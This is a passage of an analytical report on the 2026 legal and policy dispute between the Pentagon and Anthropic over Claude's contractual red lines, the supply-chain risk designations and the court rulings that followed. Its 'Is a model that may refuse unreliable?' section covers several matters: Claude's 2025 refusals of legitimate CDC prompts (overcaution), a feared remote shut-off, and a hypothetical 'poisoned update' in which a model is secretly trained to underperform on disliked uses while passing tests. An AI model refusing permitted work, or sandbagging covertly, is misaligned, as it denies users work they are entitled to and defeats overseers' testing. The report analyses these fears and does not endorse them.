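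At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, President Trump used a social media post to order every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and others. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain risk designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. He formalized the designation on March 3, under a statute that Congress wrote to keep adversaries from sabotaging sensitive systems. The next morning, Michael wrote to Amodei about the latest contract draft, "I think we are very close here." In August, the judge ruled the designation and the related bans unlawful.

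### The Pentagon's case

Trump's and Hegseth's posts were full of insults, but they contained a serious argument about who should decide how the military fights. Voters can remove a president who misuses force, but they can't remove a company's chief executive. Toh and Mullins quote Michael making a similar argument, that nobody can leave the rules and policies of the US military in the hands of one company. If Anthropic may rule out autonomous weapons, another supplier could rule out strikes on a country where it has customers, and either company could change its limits under a new owner.

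Some critics of military AI share the premise that certain decisions in warfare are the obligations of states. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that she finds it worrying that private corporations make such decisions, including when they place guardrails on a state's military use of AI (*The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, 2026).

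Second, the Pentagon argues that the law already sets limits. The Constitution, surveillance statutes and the law of war bind US forces regardless of a vendor's terms, and Congress can tighten the rules. On this view, a vendor's restriction either repeats the law or forbids something that the elected branches have chosen to allow.

Finally, a commander needs to know that a tool will be available in a crisis. Michael said his talks with Anthropic had covered missile defense, Chinese hypersonic missiles and drone swarms, according to Mint's *US drafts strict guidelines for AI companies after Pentagon's clash with Anthropic*. He wanted a steady partner for autonomous systems, "someone who's not going to wig out in the middle". In a court declaration, he said Anthropic's leaders had told him on December 4 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of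 its red lines. Michael puts the time available to stop a hypersonic missile at 90 seconds, which is too short for such a call.

The democratic argument is the strongest of these, and Amodei conceded much of it. It establishes that the government decides whether to field an autonomous weapon, but not that a particular company must supply the software, and Hegseth himself said that he had plenty of other vendors. The argument would be stronger if there were only one or two suitable suppliers, because their terms would then amount to military policy. Trump's June memorandum calls for more suppliers, which would directly address that problem.

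The argument that the law already sets limits is weaker for autonomous weapons than it seems, because the main limits on them are the Pentagon's own policy. An elected government may choose to regulate itself, but it can't then cite the law as an independent check on its choices.

The fear that Anthropic could veto an operation in progress has the least evidence behind it. Anthropic's limits were purely contractual. According to evidence that the government did not rebut in the district court, the company could not see prompts, alter the model or shut it down once it was running on the Pentagon's systems. If an officer had crossed a red line in an emergency, any dispute would have come afterward, and only if Anthropic found out. The judge also found no evidence that the company had sought a role in operational decisions beyond its usage policy. The phone call that Michael described was an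 offer to make exceptions, which would have been clumsy in combat but would have loosened the limits.

Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive, talking to a software vendor, had questioned the use of Claude in an operation. The court record does not show what worried the executive, and Michael identified nothing Anthropic did to stop the use. Before the designation, Amodei had confirmed to the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection. Press reports said that US forces used Claude in the January 2026 operation in Venezuela, but the judge's account does not name the operation the executive questioned.

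The restrictions still allowed heavy military use. The Wall Street Journal reported in March that US Central Command relied on Claude in the bombing of Iran, including for "target identification", even after Hegseth's ban. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) cites that report.

Anthropic did have leverage over the next model. To update Claude, the company has to train a new model rather than revise the old one as a software firm would, and it could refuse to supply the new model. That matters to a department in a hurry, but the effects of a refusal would take weeks or months to appear, which leaves time to switch to another vendor if one is ready.

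### The developer's case

A developer has watched its model through training and testing, so it knows more than a customer does about where the model fails. The Pentagon recognized this in its 2025 contracts. All four companies agreed to forecast the risks their products might pose, and The Intercept quotes contract language crediting them with "advanced risk forecasting tradecraft". Since the Pentagon was paying for these warnings, it is odd to treat one as a sign of hostility.

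Khlaaf doubts the companies' expertise. She told The Intercept that they have given little evidence for their forecasts and tend to stress risks that suit their own interests, and that independent assessments would serve the public better. Her objection is a good reason not to take Amodei's word for what Claude can do. But Anthropic's warning put a contract worth up to $200 million at risk, so simple commercial self-interest does not explain it well. The company may have gained in other ways, since *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that its stand was popular with its employees.

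A developer also has limited knowledge of how the military uses its model. When Bloomberg asked Amodei whether his company's tools had played a part in an American airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he did not know. He can describe how Claude tends to fail, but he cannot tell whether a command has organized its work so that someone catches the failure in time. The Pentagon can check his claims, because it and outside cloud providers evaluate each new Claude model before operational use, without Anthropic's supervision. At the February meeting, the Pentagon could have answered him with test results, but Hegseth pointed to other vendors instead.

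Anthropic's second argument is that the law has fallen behind the technology. In the emails, Amodei wrote that AI changes what is possible in the surveillance of Americans "in ways that existing law was not written to address". Suppose an agency may lawfully read public posts and buy certain commercial records. When people had to do the reading, the time it took limited how many citizens the agency could follow. A model could use the same material to profile millions of people individually, and every step might still be legal. The Pentagon can say that Congress has left such work lawful, but Anthropic can answer that Congress did not choose to allow something it never considered.

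Third, the company argues that it asked for little. It gave up most of its restrictions, kept two, and had no technical means of enforcing either. That is a strong reply to Hegseth's charge that the company wanted a veto over military operations.

The two restrictions were narrow, but it could be unclear what they covered. If a navy used Claude to rank incoming missiles for an interceptor that fires under human supervision, lawyers could disagree over whether that was lethal autonomous warfare. They could also disagree over how many Americans an agency must watch before its surveillance counts as "mass" surveillance. An officer unsure of the answer might avoid a use the contract allows, which is a real problem for a force that wants to move fast. Better definitions would reduce that problem, and Michael and Amodei were still exchanging drafts the day after the formal designation.

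### Reliability and civil liberties

Amodei argues both from what Claude can do reliably and from what a government should not do to its citizens, and better models can remove only the objection about reliability.

If Claude makes too many mistakes to choose targets alone, a later model may make fewer, and trials can show when that happens. Michael seems to have a similar view. He told a podcast that he wanted a partner for autonomous systems "because someday it'll be real", and that early versions were starting to appear. This suggests that he and Amodei agree that full autonomy is not ready but disagree about who should decide when it is. A contract could address this by ending the restriction once a model passes an agreed test under realistic conditions.

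The objection to mass surveillance grows stronger as models improve, because a model that reads records more accurately is more useful for watching a population. Legislators would have to address this by deciding what the government may do with information it is already allowed to hold.

The two claims do not match the two restrictions exactly. Amodei also had a reliability concern about surveillance, that Claude might gather more information about Americans than its user intended. Some objections to autonomous weapons would apply even if the weapons were perfectly accurate. Soldiers can refuse an illegal order, and a government that needs fewer soldiers to use force has fewer people to persuade. Better models could resolve the reliability concern Amodei raised in the negotiations, but they would not resolve this political objection.

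Trump's June memorandum bans using advanced AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities" against US citizens, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. The White House called civil liberties "non-negotiable" in a fact sheet quoted in MeriTalk's *White House Orders AI Push Across National Security Agencies*. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the privacy group EPIC, dismisses the memorandum's assurances on rights and privacy as lip service. A ban on unlawful surveillance does not cover surveillance that is lawful because the law is old, which was Amodei's concern.

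### What other developers accepted

Anthropic's competitors agreed to the Pentagon's wording, but the public record of their terms is incomplete. Albergotti relied on people briefed on the negotiations. The Intercept obtained more than 400 pages of contract papers through a lawsuit, but many were heavily redacted. In May 2026, the Pentagon announced a further round of agreements for classified networks, covering "lawful operational purposes", according to GovWin IQ's *The Latest Federal AI Developments Impacting Contractors*. SiliconANGLE's *Pentagon inks AI procurement deals with seven companies, leaves out Anthropic* (2026) reports that the first announcement covered seven companies, not including Anthropic. GovWin IQ lists Oracle as an eighth.

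| Developer and setting | Permitted use | Limits | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, Claude Gov, before the designation | Most national security work | Contract bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans; no technical enforcement | District court |
| Google and xAI, GenAI.mil | "All lawful uses" | Both companies removed some restrictions built into their models | Albergotti |
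| OpenAI, GenAI.mil, February 2026 | "All lawful uses" | The ordinary guardrails of the public ChatGPT | Albergotti |
| OpenAI, classified networks, February 27, 2026 | Any use the government deems legal, as The Intercept reads the deal | OpenAI says the contract bars mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions | The Intercept |
| SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle, classified networks, May 2026 | "Lawful operational purposes" | Unclear | GovWin IQ |

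OpenAI says its classified deal includes both of the restrictions that Anthropic could not get. OODA Loop's *What Rights Do AI Companies Have in Government Contracts?* points out that OpenAI claimed these restrictions while also accepting the "any lawful use" standard. OpenAI reached the agreement on the day of Anthropic's deadline, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the deal "definitely rushed".

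Whether those terms are compatible depends on which one prevails when a use is legal but crosses a red line. If the red line prevails, the Pentagon granted OpenAI much of what it had refused Anthropic, so its stated principle was negotiable. If lawful use prevails, the red lines add little to existing law. The Intercept argues that lawful use prevails in practice. The released papers do not show which term prevails, because the government blacked out the entire "System Oversight" section. Google's and xAI's papers contain no such section, but the government has not yet produced those companies' agreements for classified networks, so the section's absence proves little.

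In an internal memo that the press later published, Amodei called the safety layer in OpenAI's deal "safety theater". He wrote it hours after his company had lost the business to a rival, and he may not have seen the contract.

Unlike contract terms, safeguards built into a model work even if the customer ignores the contract. They are also closer to the veto the Pentagon fears, since a model can refuse in the middle of a task. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to work with its partners and the government to fix the problem. The Pentagon accepted OpenAI's ordinary guardrails on GenAI.mil, which could at least interrupt a user's work, but objected to Anthropic's contract terms even though they could not interrupt an operation.

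It did try to reduce such refusals. One of the released documents defines "OpenAI Mission Models" as models for national security work with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI told The Intercept that the document was an early Pentagon draft, that it had rejected the language, and that the signed contract does not contain it. Even by that account, the Pentagon asked for a model that would rarely refuse. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the final version, then withdrew the confirmation within hours. The Pentagon later said the phrase appears in no active contract with OpenAI. The February 27 contract has a section headed "OpenAI Mission Models", but its text is redacted.

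A model can also refuse a blatant request more easily than it can recognize a forbidden purpose. The Intercept found that the public version of ChatGPT declines to help rank targets for drone strikes. But an agency building profiles of a whole population could submit one person's records at a time and ask for a summary, and each request would look like ordinary office work. Inside a weapon, a model might receive only an image and an instruction to label the vehicle in it. Someone has to monitor the pattern of use to recognize the purpose, and Anthropic could not see that pattern. Claude Gov recorded risk scores for prompts, but the company could not read them.

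OpenAI may be somewhat better able to notice misuse, because under the February contract it will place engineers with the military, including at combatant commands, to help government staff set up and use its system. But the engineers' job is to make the system work, and nothing in the released text gives them authority to stop a use.

Competition weakens all of these limits. Once Google and xAI had accepted "all lawful uses", Anthropic's refusal could change which model the Pentagon used for a task, but it was unlikely to prevent the task. A restriction that only one vendor imposes is therefore a weak protection for civil liberties. According to Albergotti, some OpenAI employees supported their company's deal partly because they did not want xAI's Grok to gain an advantage. Switching vendors may not give the Pentagon a more reliable model, because a rival's willingness to sign is not evidence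 that its model makes fewer mistakes.

The Pentagon also lost time by insisting on "any lawful use." On March 5 its chief information officer gave the department 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from all its systems and networks. Toh and Mullins wrote in late October that it was still unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement, and they cited press reports that Claude was difficult to remove from critical systems. Some of those reports date from March, so the difficulty may have eased since. But units had been using Claude under the two restrictions for about a year, and taking a working model away from them was a delay by the standard of Hegseth's own memo.

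## How courts and Congress have treated developers' limits

Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk twice on March 3, 2026, under separate statutes. Either designation lets the Pentagon exclude a company's products from its systems and from its contractors' work on those systems. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California held one designation unlawful on August 27, but the US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit upheld the other on September 25, by two votes to one.

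For now, the Pentagon may keep removing Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in defense work, according to *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026). But the appeals ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government. Lin had also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order that military contractors do no business with the company, according to Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). A firm that writes software for both the Army and a bank can therefore use Claude in its work for the bank but not for the Army.

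### Two definitions of a supply-chain risk

The statute in Lin's case, 10 U.S.C. 3252, dates from the defense authorization act for 2011. Senators worried that a globalized computer industry had left the Pentagon's networks open to attack. A legal analysis in Lawfare traces the law to a breach in which a foreign intelligence service got into classified networks with malware on a USB drive. Congress defined the risk as one that "an adversary may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a national security system to spy on it or degrade it.

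The D.C. Circuit's case concerned 41 U.S.C. 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The appeals court's reading depends on two places where that section's definition is broader.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who poses the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| Catch-all for harmful acts | "otherwise subvert" | "otherwise manipulate" |
| Court | Northern District of California (Lin) | D.C. Circuit (Katsas and Rao; Henderson dissenting) |
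| How the court read it | Covert acts and hacks | What a company does, whatever its motive |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld |

An American company that openly argues about its contract is certainly a "person," but it is hard to call it an "adversary." The difference between the verbs matters as much. To "subvert" a system is to turn it against its owner, while "manipulate" can mean either hostile interference or simply handling something. Lawyers often read a catch-all term in light of the words listed before it, which would give "manipulate" a hostile meaning, but the D.C. Circuit majority chose the neutral one.

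### Why Lin ruled for Anthropic

Lin reviewed Trump's order to federal agencies, Hegseth's social media post, and the formal designation under section 3252. She ruled against the government on statutory, procedural and constitutional grounds.

On the statute, the government argued that Anthropic's hostile public statements and its questions about one use of Claude raised a risk that the company would resort to sabotage if it did not get its way. Lin saw no explanation of how openly insisting on contract terms would lead a company to tamper in secret. She wrote that if a vendor became a potential adversary whenever it asked probing questions or bargained stubbornly, the statute would place no limit on the secretary.

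The designation had clear procedural faults. Before excluding a company, the secretary must determine in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and must tell Congress which alternatives he considered. Hegseth asserted that there were none, but the record contains no discussion of alternatives. Pentagon regulations also require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. Emil Michael wrote it instead, while he was negotiating with Anthropic. His four-page memo is dated March 2, the first business day after Hegseth publicly ordered the designation.

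For its free speech claim, Anthropic had to show that its protected speech was a substantial motive for the government's actions. The government could still win by proving that it would have taken the same actions without the speech. Lin found this motive in the government's statements. Hegseth had accused the company of "arrogance", and Michael had written that the risk grew as Anthropic became "increasingly hostile" in the press.

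The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused the contract terms without saying so publicly. This was its best argument on the point, because Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years and ran into trouble only when it refused the terms. Lin rejected the argument on the facts, because officials had cleared and praised the company with the restrictions in place, and nobody recorded a supply-chain concern until the dispute became public.

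She also held that Anthropic should have received notice and a chance to answer before the government acted. She relied partly on the D.C. Circuit's own August 2026 decision about Hesai, which the Pentagon had listed as a Chinese military company. Anthropic could have corrected a basic misunderstanding of its technology if anyone had shown it Michael's memo, and the government gave no evidence of an emergency that would excuse acting without notice and a chance to answer.

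Lin's ruling left the Pentagon free to end its contracts with Anthropic lawfully and buy from someone else. It did not give developers a right to sell to the military on their own terms. Lin also rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, because the company had not met its burden on that point.

### Why the D.C. Circuit ruled for the Pentagon

On April 8, the same three appeals judges refused to suspend the section 4713 designation while the case went on. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes them weighing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing how the Pentagon obtains vital AI during a war. They also traced the designation to a refusal by Anthropic, according to the text in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department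 of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Lin would trace the government's actions to Anthropic's criticism.

At the May hearing, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, both Trump appointees, questioned whether a court could second-guess Hegseth (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, 2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, a George H. W. Bush nominee, called the Pentagon's actions "spectacular overreach" (Whitford, *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or ‘spectacular overreach’*, 2026). The judges split the same way in their September votes.

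Katsas, writing for the majority, read "otherwise manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control", according to Anthropic's later petition, which The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* quotes. The judges had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's "noble intentions", but the definition depended on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

Anthropic acknowledges that it builds restrictions into Claude that stop it from performing certain tasks. Huamani reports that the majority concluded from this that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" the company might design Claude to withhold functions the department considered necessary and covered by contract. The majority found "ample support" for the designation and rejected Anthropic's free-speech and due-process claims. It treated the Pentagon's procedural shortfalls as harmless, reasoning that an earlier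 chance to respond would not have changed Hegseth's decision.

Henderson disagreed about the statute, arguing that it does not treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as grounds for a blacklisting. *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, a US news report reposted by Formosa Deportiva, is the source of that quotation. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse summary says she argued that Anthropic did fall within the definition. This is almost certainly a slip for "did not", since she would otherwise have agreed with the majority on the main statutory question.

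The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions, reasoning that section 4713 does not require a bad motive on the company's part. That reconciles the two readings of the statutes but does less to reconcile the rulings on retaliation. The same secretary made both designations on the same day, after the same dispute, so it would be odd if speech was the decisive cause of only one. The broader statute may have given the Pentagon a lawful reason that would have led it to act even without the speech. But Lin had considered a very similar claim and did not believe it.

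The courts also differ over how far to trust the executive. The majority treated the designation mainly as an operational judgment, while Lin treated it mainly as a punishment. Just Security argues that judges would have strong reasons to defer if the Pentagon had simply concluded that Claude was unfit for sensitive military work, since that is an operational judgment within its expertise. The case for deference is weaker when the record suggests that officials used national security as a pretext for punishing a critic, and Supreme Court precedent does not settle which standard then applies.

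### Is a model that may refuse unreliable?

The statutory argument rests on the government's claim that commanders can't depend on a model that might refuse an order or whose maker objects to some uses. Katsas accepted much of this claim when he wrote of the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing important operations to fail.

The claim is partly right. Whether software crashes or declines a request makes little difference to a soldier who needs an answer in ten seconds, or to a force that has built its procedures around the software. A definition of reliability that counted only accidental failures would leave out refusals, which commanders also care about.

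But the government has offered several kinds of evidence under this heading, and they support different conclusions.

#### A switch in Anthropic's hands

In his March 2 memo, Michael warned of a "black box controlled by a hostile party", with hidden biases or backdoors, that Anthropic might disable or alter during a military operation. In a sworn declaration on March 17, he called it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation.

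He omitted that claim from his next declaration, a week later, and the government never rebutted Anthropic's evidence that it had no such access. Government lawyers later told the district court that real-time access was not the department's "true concern". Lin took the change as a sign that officials had decided first and looked for reasons afterward.

The D.C. Circuit majority's stated fear was about Claude's design, which Anthropic settles before delivery, so its reasoning did not depend on the claim that Anthropic had a remote switch. When that claim failed, it badly damaged the government's case in California, where the sincerity of the government's reasons was at issue, but did much less damage in Washington.

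Michael also warned of "drift", meaning that Claude might get worse as Anthropic introduced new data. Lin found that a deployed Claude model does not change by itself, and that the Pentagon decides whether to install a replacement.

#### The refusals at the CDC

The government's briefs repeatedly cited a 2025 incident in which Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). This is the government's most concrete evidence, because Claude did refuse requests from an agency with legitimate work to do.

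Lin gave the CDC incident little weight as evidence that Anthropic might commit sabotage in the future. The CDC was using the commercial version of Claude, not the one for national security customers, and Anthropic helped fix the problem. Lin found nothing to suggest that the CDC considered the limits malicious or even negligent, or that it was unhappy with the fix.

The incident would look different under the majority's test, which considers only the company's actions. A well-meant safety filter that blocks a public-health office would still be a restriction that stops a government user from working. The incident would then show a real drawback of general-purpose safeguards, but not that the drawback is unique to Anthropic or that a vendor can't remove it.

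The Pentagon can also measure how often such refusals occur, since it already tests each new Claude model with prompts that imitate real tasks. If testers run 3,000 representative prompts and see no refusals, they can be about 95 percent confident that the true refusal rate on such prompts is below one in a thousand. That estimate applies only to prompts like those in the test, so a model might still refuse unexpectedly in an unusual emergency. Every supplier's model has this limitation, which is a reason for better tests.

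#### A poisoned update

By the summer the government had settled on the subtler fear that Anthropic might secretly train a future model to underperform in uses the company disliked, and that ordinary testing might miss the change.

This is the strongest version of the argument. An engineer can read a conventional program's code, but nobody can tell what a large model was built to do by reading its weights. A designer could make a model that passes every test the testers think of but behaves badly on some rare input. A company with a sincere moral objection to a use has a motive to do this that an indifferent company lacks, and a cautious buyer would take that into account.

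Still, the government conceded before Lin that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model, and it did not claim that its audit of existing Anthropic technology had found any tampering. Its remaining concern was distrust of the company. By its own account, a signed contract would not have resolved that distrust, because Anthropic might have altered the model whatever the contract allowed. This position is hard to reconcile with Michael's continued attempts to reach a contract and with later events. In April, after Anthropic announced its Mythos model, senior White House officials discussed working with the company on it, and news reports said that the National Security Agency had begun to deploy it.

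A developer's open objection is evidence of motive, but the Pentagon can also use it to identify risks. A supplier that shared Anthropic's doubts and kept quiet would be harder to guard against. The September ruling therefore gives developers a reason to be less open. The Pentagon pays them partly to forecast their models' risks, but if a frank account of a model's limits can help justify a blacklisting, company lawyers will advise saying less, and units will discover those limits in the field.

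None of this obliges the Pentagon to rely on a supplier it distrusts. It can test more, keep a second vendor ready, or stop buying. The Lawfare analysis makes the same point about section 3252, that the government needs no extraordinary power to drop a vendor. The government replied in court that ordinary procurement powers would not address Anthropic's role as a subcontractor in other companies' products. That worry is reasonable because contractors had built Claude into their work so widely. Lin noted that Michael's memo did not mention it, and that existing rules on barred subcontractors appear to address it.

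### Who sided with whom

Outsiders can advise a court through friend-of-the-court, or amicus, briefs. The imbalance in the briefs filed in the D.C. Circuit was striking, although the number of briefs proves nothing because advocacy groups choose which cases to join.

The America First Policy Institute (AFPI) says it filed the only one for the government. Its senior fellow Joel Thayer argues that officials answerable to the president and the public must set the terms of war. After Lin's ruling, he agreed with her that invoking national security can't end judicial review. But he said a company can't expect to benefit from a place inside military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". The Pentagon makes the same democratic argument, and both versions are weaker when other suppliers are available.

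The docket kept by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse lists former service secretaries, retired senior officers and former national security officials among those who filed in support of Anthropic. Their support matters to the debate about speed because they have run military departments or commanded forces, so they can't easily be dismissed as unfamiliar with military needs. Employees of OpenAI and Google, which compete with Anthropic, also filed in its support, in a personal capacity. So did 149 former judges and a group of Catholic theologians.

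The trade associations had the most direct evidence about adoption. The *Trade Associations Amicus Brief* (2026), filed in Washington by TechNet and three other technology groups, discusses the case there alongside the parallel one in California. In the California case, associations of government contractors described "contracts terminated, partnerships frozen, workflows thrown into disarray". They reported that members had no clear guidance on what to do where Claude's work was already part of their products, and that some would have to re-engineer products they sold to the Pentagon. The associations speak for companies with money at stake, so some exaggeration is likely. But Lin also had undisputed evidence that defense contractors had begun to reassess their reliance on Claude, and that over one hundred business customers had contacted Anthropic in alarm. The order was meant to secure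 dependable AI for the military, but it led many of the military's suppliers to start replacing software that worked.

Civil-liberties groups on both the left and the right supported Anthropic in court. In their *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), the American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for Democracy and Technology asked the D.C. Circuit for leave to support the company's early request for relief. The libertarian Cato Institute joined free-speech and digital-rights organizations in backing Anthropic before Judge Lin, in FIRE, EFF and others' *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026). In the same case, 38 people working in AI warned that the government's actions would chill professional debate about AI's risks.

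### The petition for a rehearing

On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's complaint that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility. Anthropic also objects to the skipped notice, the treatment of earlier due-process decisions and the rejection of its retaliation claim.

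The complaint about breadth has some force. Every software maker arranges and controls what its product does, and makers deliberately leave functions out of most products. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), published by a trade association that had filed a brief, makes a similar criticism and stresses the uncertainty for contractors. The Pentagon can answer that the majority still looked for a reasonable basis in the evidence, and found it in restrictions that affected military work. A spreadsheet program that lacks a feature would be unlikely to meet that standard. But a cloud provider with its own policy on surveillance might, and so might OpenAI, if the red lines it claims for its own Pentagon contract ever interfered with an officer's work.

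Former CIA director Leon Panetta, former security officials and Catholic theologians supported the petition on October 20, arguing among other things that Anthropic's position strengthens the American lead in AI (Foretek, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*, 2026). In November, AFPI urged the court to deny the petition, citing Anthropic's own warnings about the dangers of frontier models (Foretek, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*, 2026). The government opposed the petition on November 18, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). This is hard to reconcile with its view that the designation was vital in wartime, although a case with large stakes can still depend on narrow facts.

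The petition was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. He relies on three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings for the executive. Three cases are a weak basis for a forecast, and courts of appeals seldom rehear cases.

The Ninth Circuit had put the government's appeal of Lin's earlier temporary order on hold, at both sides' request, until the D.C. Circuit ruled. Lin and the D.C. Circuit applied different statutes, so their rulings on the definition of a supply-chain risk can both stand. The Supreme Court is more likely to take up their disagreement over retaliation and fair process.

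### What Congress has done

Both courts were interpreting wording that Congress wrote with other threats in mind, and Congress could settle the matter by changing it. Congress could add the word "adversary" to section 4713, or exclude limits that a supplier openly declares in its contract. It could also state in law that the military needs suppliers without such limits.

Congress also had an early chance to intervene. Section 3252 requires the secretary to tell congressional committees which milder measures he considered. Hegseth sent six identical letters that left this out, and Congress did not ask for more. Lin declined to treat Congress's inaction as approval because the committees had never received the required explanation.

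The main proposal on weapons is the Senate Armed Services Committee's plan to put the Pentagon's human-judgment standard into the defense authorization act for fiscal 2027. A use that violated the standard would then be unlawful, so a contract clause allowing "any lawful use" would no longer cover it. Developers would get some protection without having to insist on their own terms, and the Pentagon could no longer complain that a private company had set the rule.

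The protection would be modest, because the standard is vague, does not forbid fully autonomous weapons, and does not address whether Claude is good enough to control one. The text is also a committee draft, which can change before both chambers agree on it.

The Senate also has a bill before it on incident reporting by large suppliers of AI to the Pentagon, according to The Vanguard USA. Reports of failures could help officials learn whether refusals or errors do more damage in practice. Both courts had very little data on this question. A reporting duty would not change which uses of AI are lawful.

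Surveillance needs different legislation, because Anthropic objected to surveillance that old laws do not prohibit. If Congress limited how agencies may combine and analyze the records they already hold, an "any lawful use" clause would make the new limit apply to every AI contract, including those with developers that never asked for such a limit.

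## Testing and procurement rules as obstacles to speed

A developer's usage policy is one of many things that can delay an AI tool. On the speed-first view, the Pentagon's own rules on testing, security approval and contracting cause more of the delay, and Hegseth can rewrite most of those rules without the consent of a company or a judge.

Hegseth's Department of War memo of January 2026 covers these rules under the heading "Wartime Approach to Blockers". In it, he orders the department to "eliminate blockers to" data sharing, authorizations to operate, test and evaluation, certification, contracting and hiring, along with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding". For testing, this could mean fixing problems such as a shortage of test ranges, which would bring more tests, sooner. It could also mean running fewer tests, since the words "other policies" suggest that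 tests are themselves among the policies in the way. The official account of Hegseth's speech three days later, Lopez's *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, fits the second reading better. Lopez describes the aim as eliminating "naysayers" whose work puts barriers in the way of AI.

### The Barrier Removal Board

Hegseth told Emil Michael to set up a Barrier Removal Board that meets every month. It can waive any "non-statutory" requirement, meaning one set by the department's own directives, manuals and instructions rather than by an act of Congress, and can pass obstacles up to the deputy secretary. Sankar, an executive at Palantir, which sells software to the Pentagon, writes that the great inhibitors of speed are thousands of "invisible" rules that the department has imposed on itself, and that the people doing the work will tell the board which of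 these rules stop them from succeeding. Sankar has a commercial interest in faster buying, but his complaint is believable because large organizations add rules after failures and usually don't make anyone responsible for removing old ones.

The board has no power over statutes. By law, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation must oversee operational tests of all major acquisition programs, as the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, explains in *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*. The board cannot waive that duty or the AI duties that Congress wrote into the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026. But much of what governs AI testing is only policy, including Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons and the manual on testing AI-enabled systems that the director's office issued in 2024. As the memo is worded, the board could waive requirements in either.

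The directive already allowed the deputy secretary to waive the senior reviews of an autonomous weapon when there is an urgent military need, according to Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*. Section 1061 of the fiscal 2026 act now requires the Pentagon to notify Congress in writing within 30 days of any such waiver, with an unclassified account of the reason, the weapon and the expected duration. Hegseth does not say in the memo whether the board must use this waiver process.

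He also does not require the board to publish its waivers. None has come to light, but the board may be keeping them private. Outsiders can't tell whether it is removing duplicate forms or waiving tests. This is more of a concern because Michael, whose board can waive checks, also tracks the pace of deployment and oversees the testing of autonomous weapons during development.

A companion memo of the same date abolished three coordinating groups and created a second body under Michael, the CTO Action Group, to set technical direction and clear "bureaucratic blockers", according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*. The law firm expects the two bodies to shorten contracting, testing and authorization, but it also expects the department to keep demanding strict cybersecurity from contractors.

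### What testing fits in 30 days

Hegseth told the CDAO to arrange with vendors for the latest models to be deployable within 30 days of public release, and he made this a "primary procurement criterion" for future models. The only other criterion he described this way was "model objectivity", for which the CDAO had 90 days to write benchmarks. He did not name skill at military tasks as a primary criterion, although measures of mission impact are supposed to guide funding later.

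Jessica Tillipman, the procurement-law specialist, told WashingtonExec that 30 days is "an extraordinary pace for a department that spent years building lifecycle testing". *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026), a paper by a Navy engineering officer, concludes that existing processes can't meet the deadline and proposes matching the process to the risk. Chatbots and other low-risk office tools would get a 72-hour automated check. A logistics or intelligence-analysis model already certified by one service would get a 15-day review before another service used it. Weapons and targeting tools would still need full testing, with no fixed time limit.

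Thirty days contain about 21 working days. The schedule below shows how the CDAO might use them for an office chatbot. The first line comes from Courtney's proposal, and the other times are assumptions.

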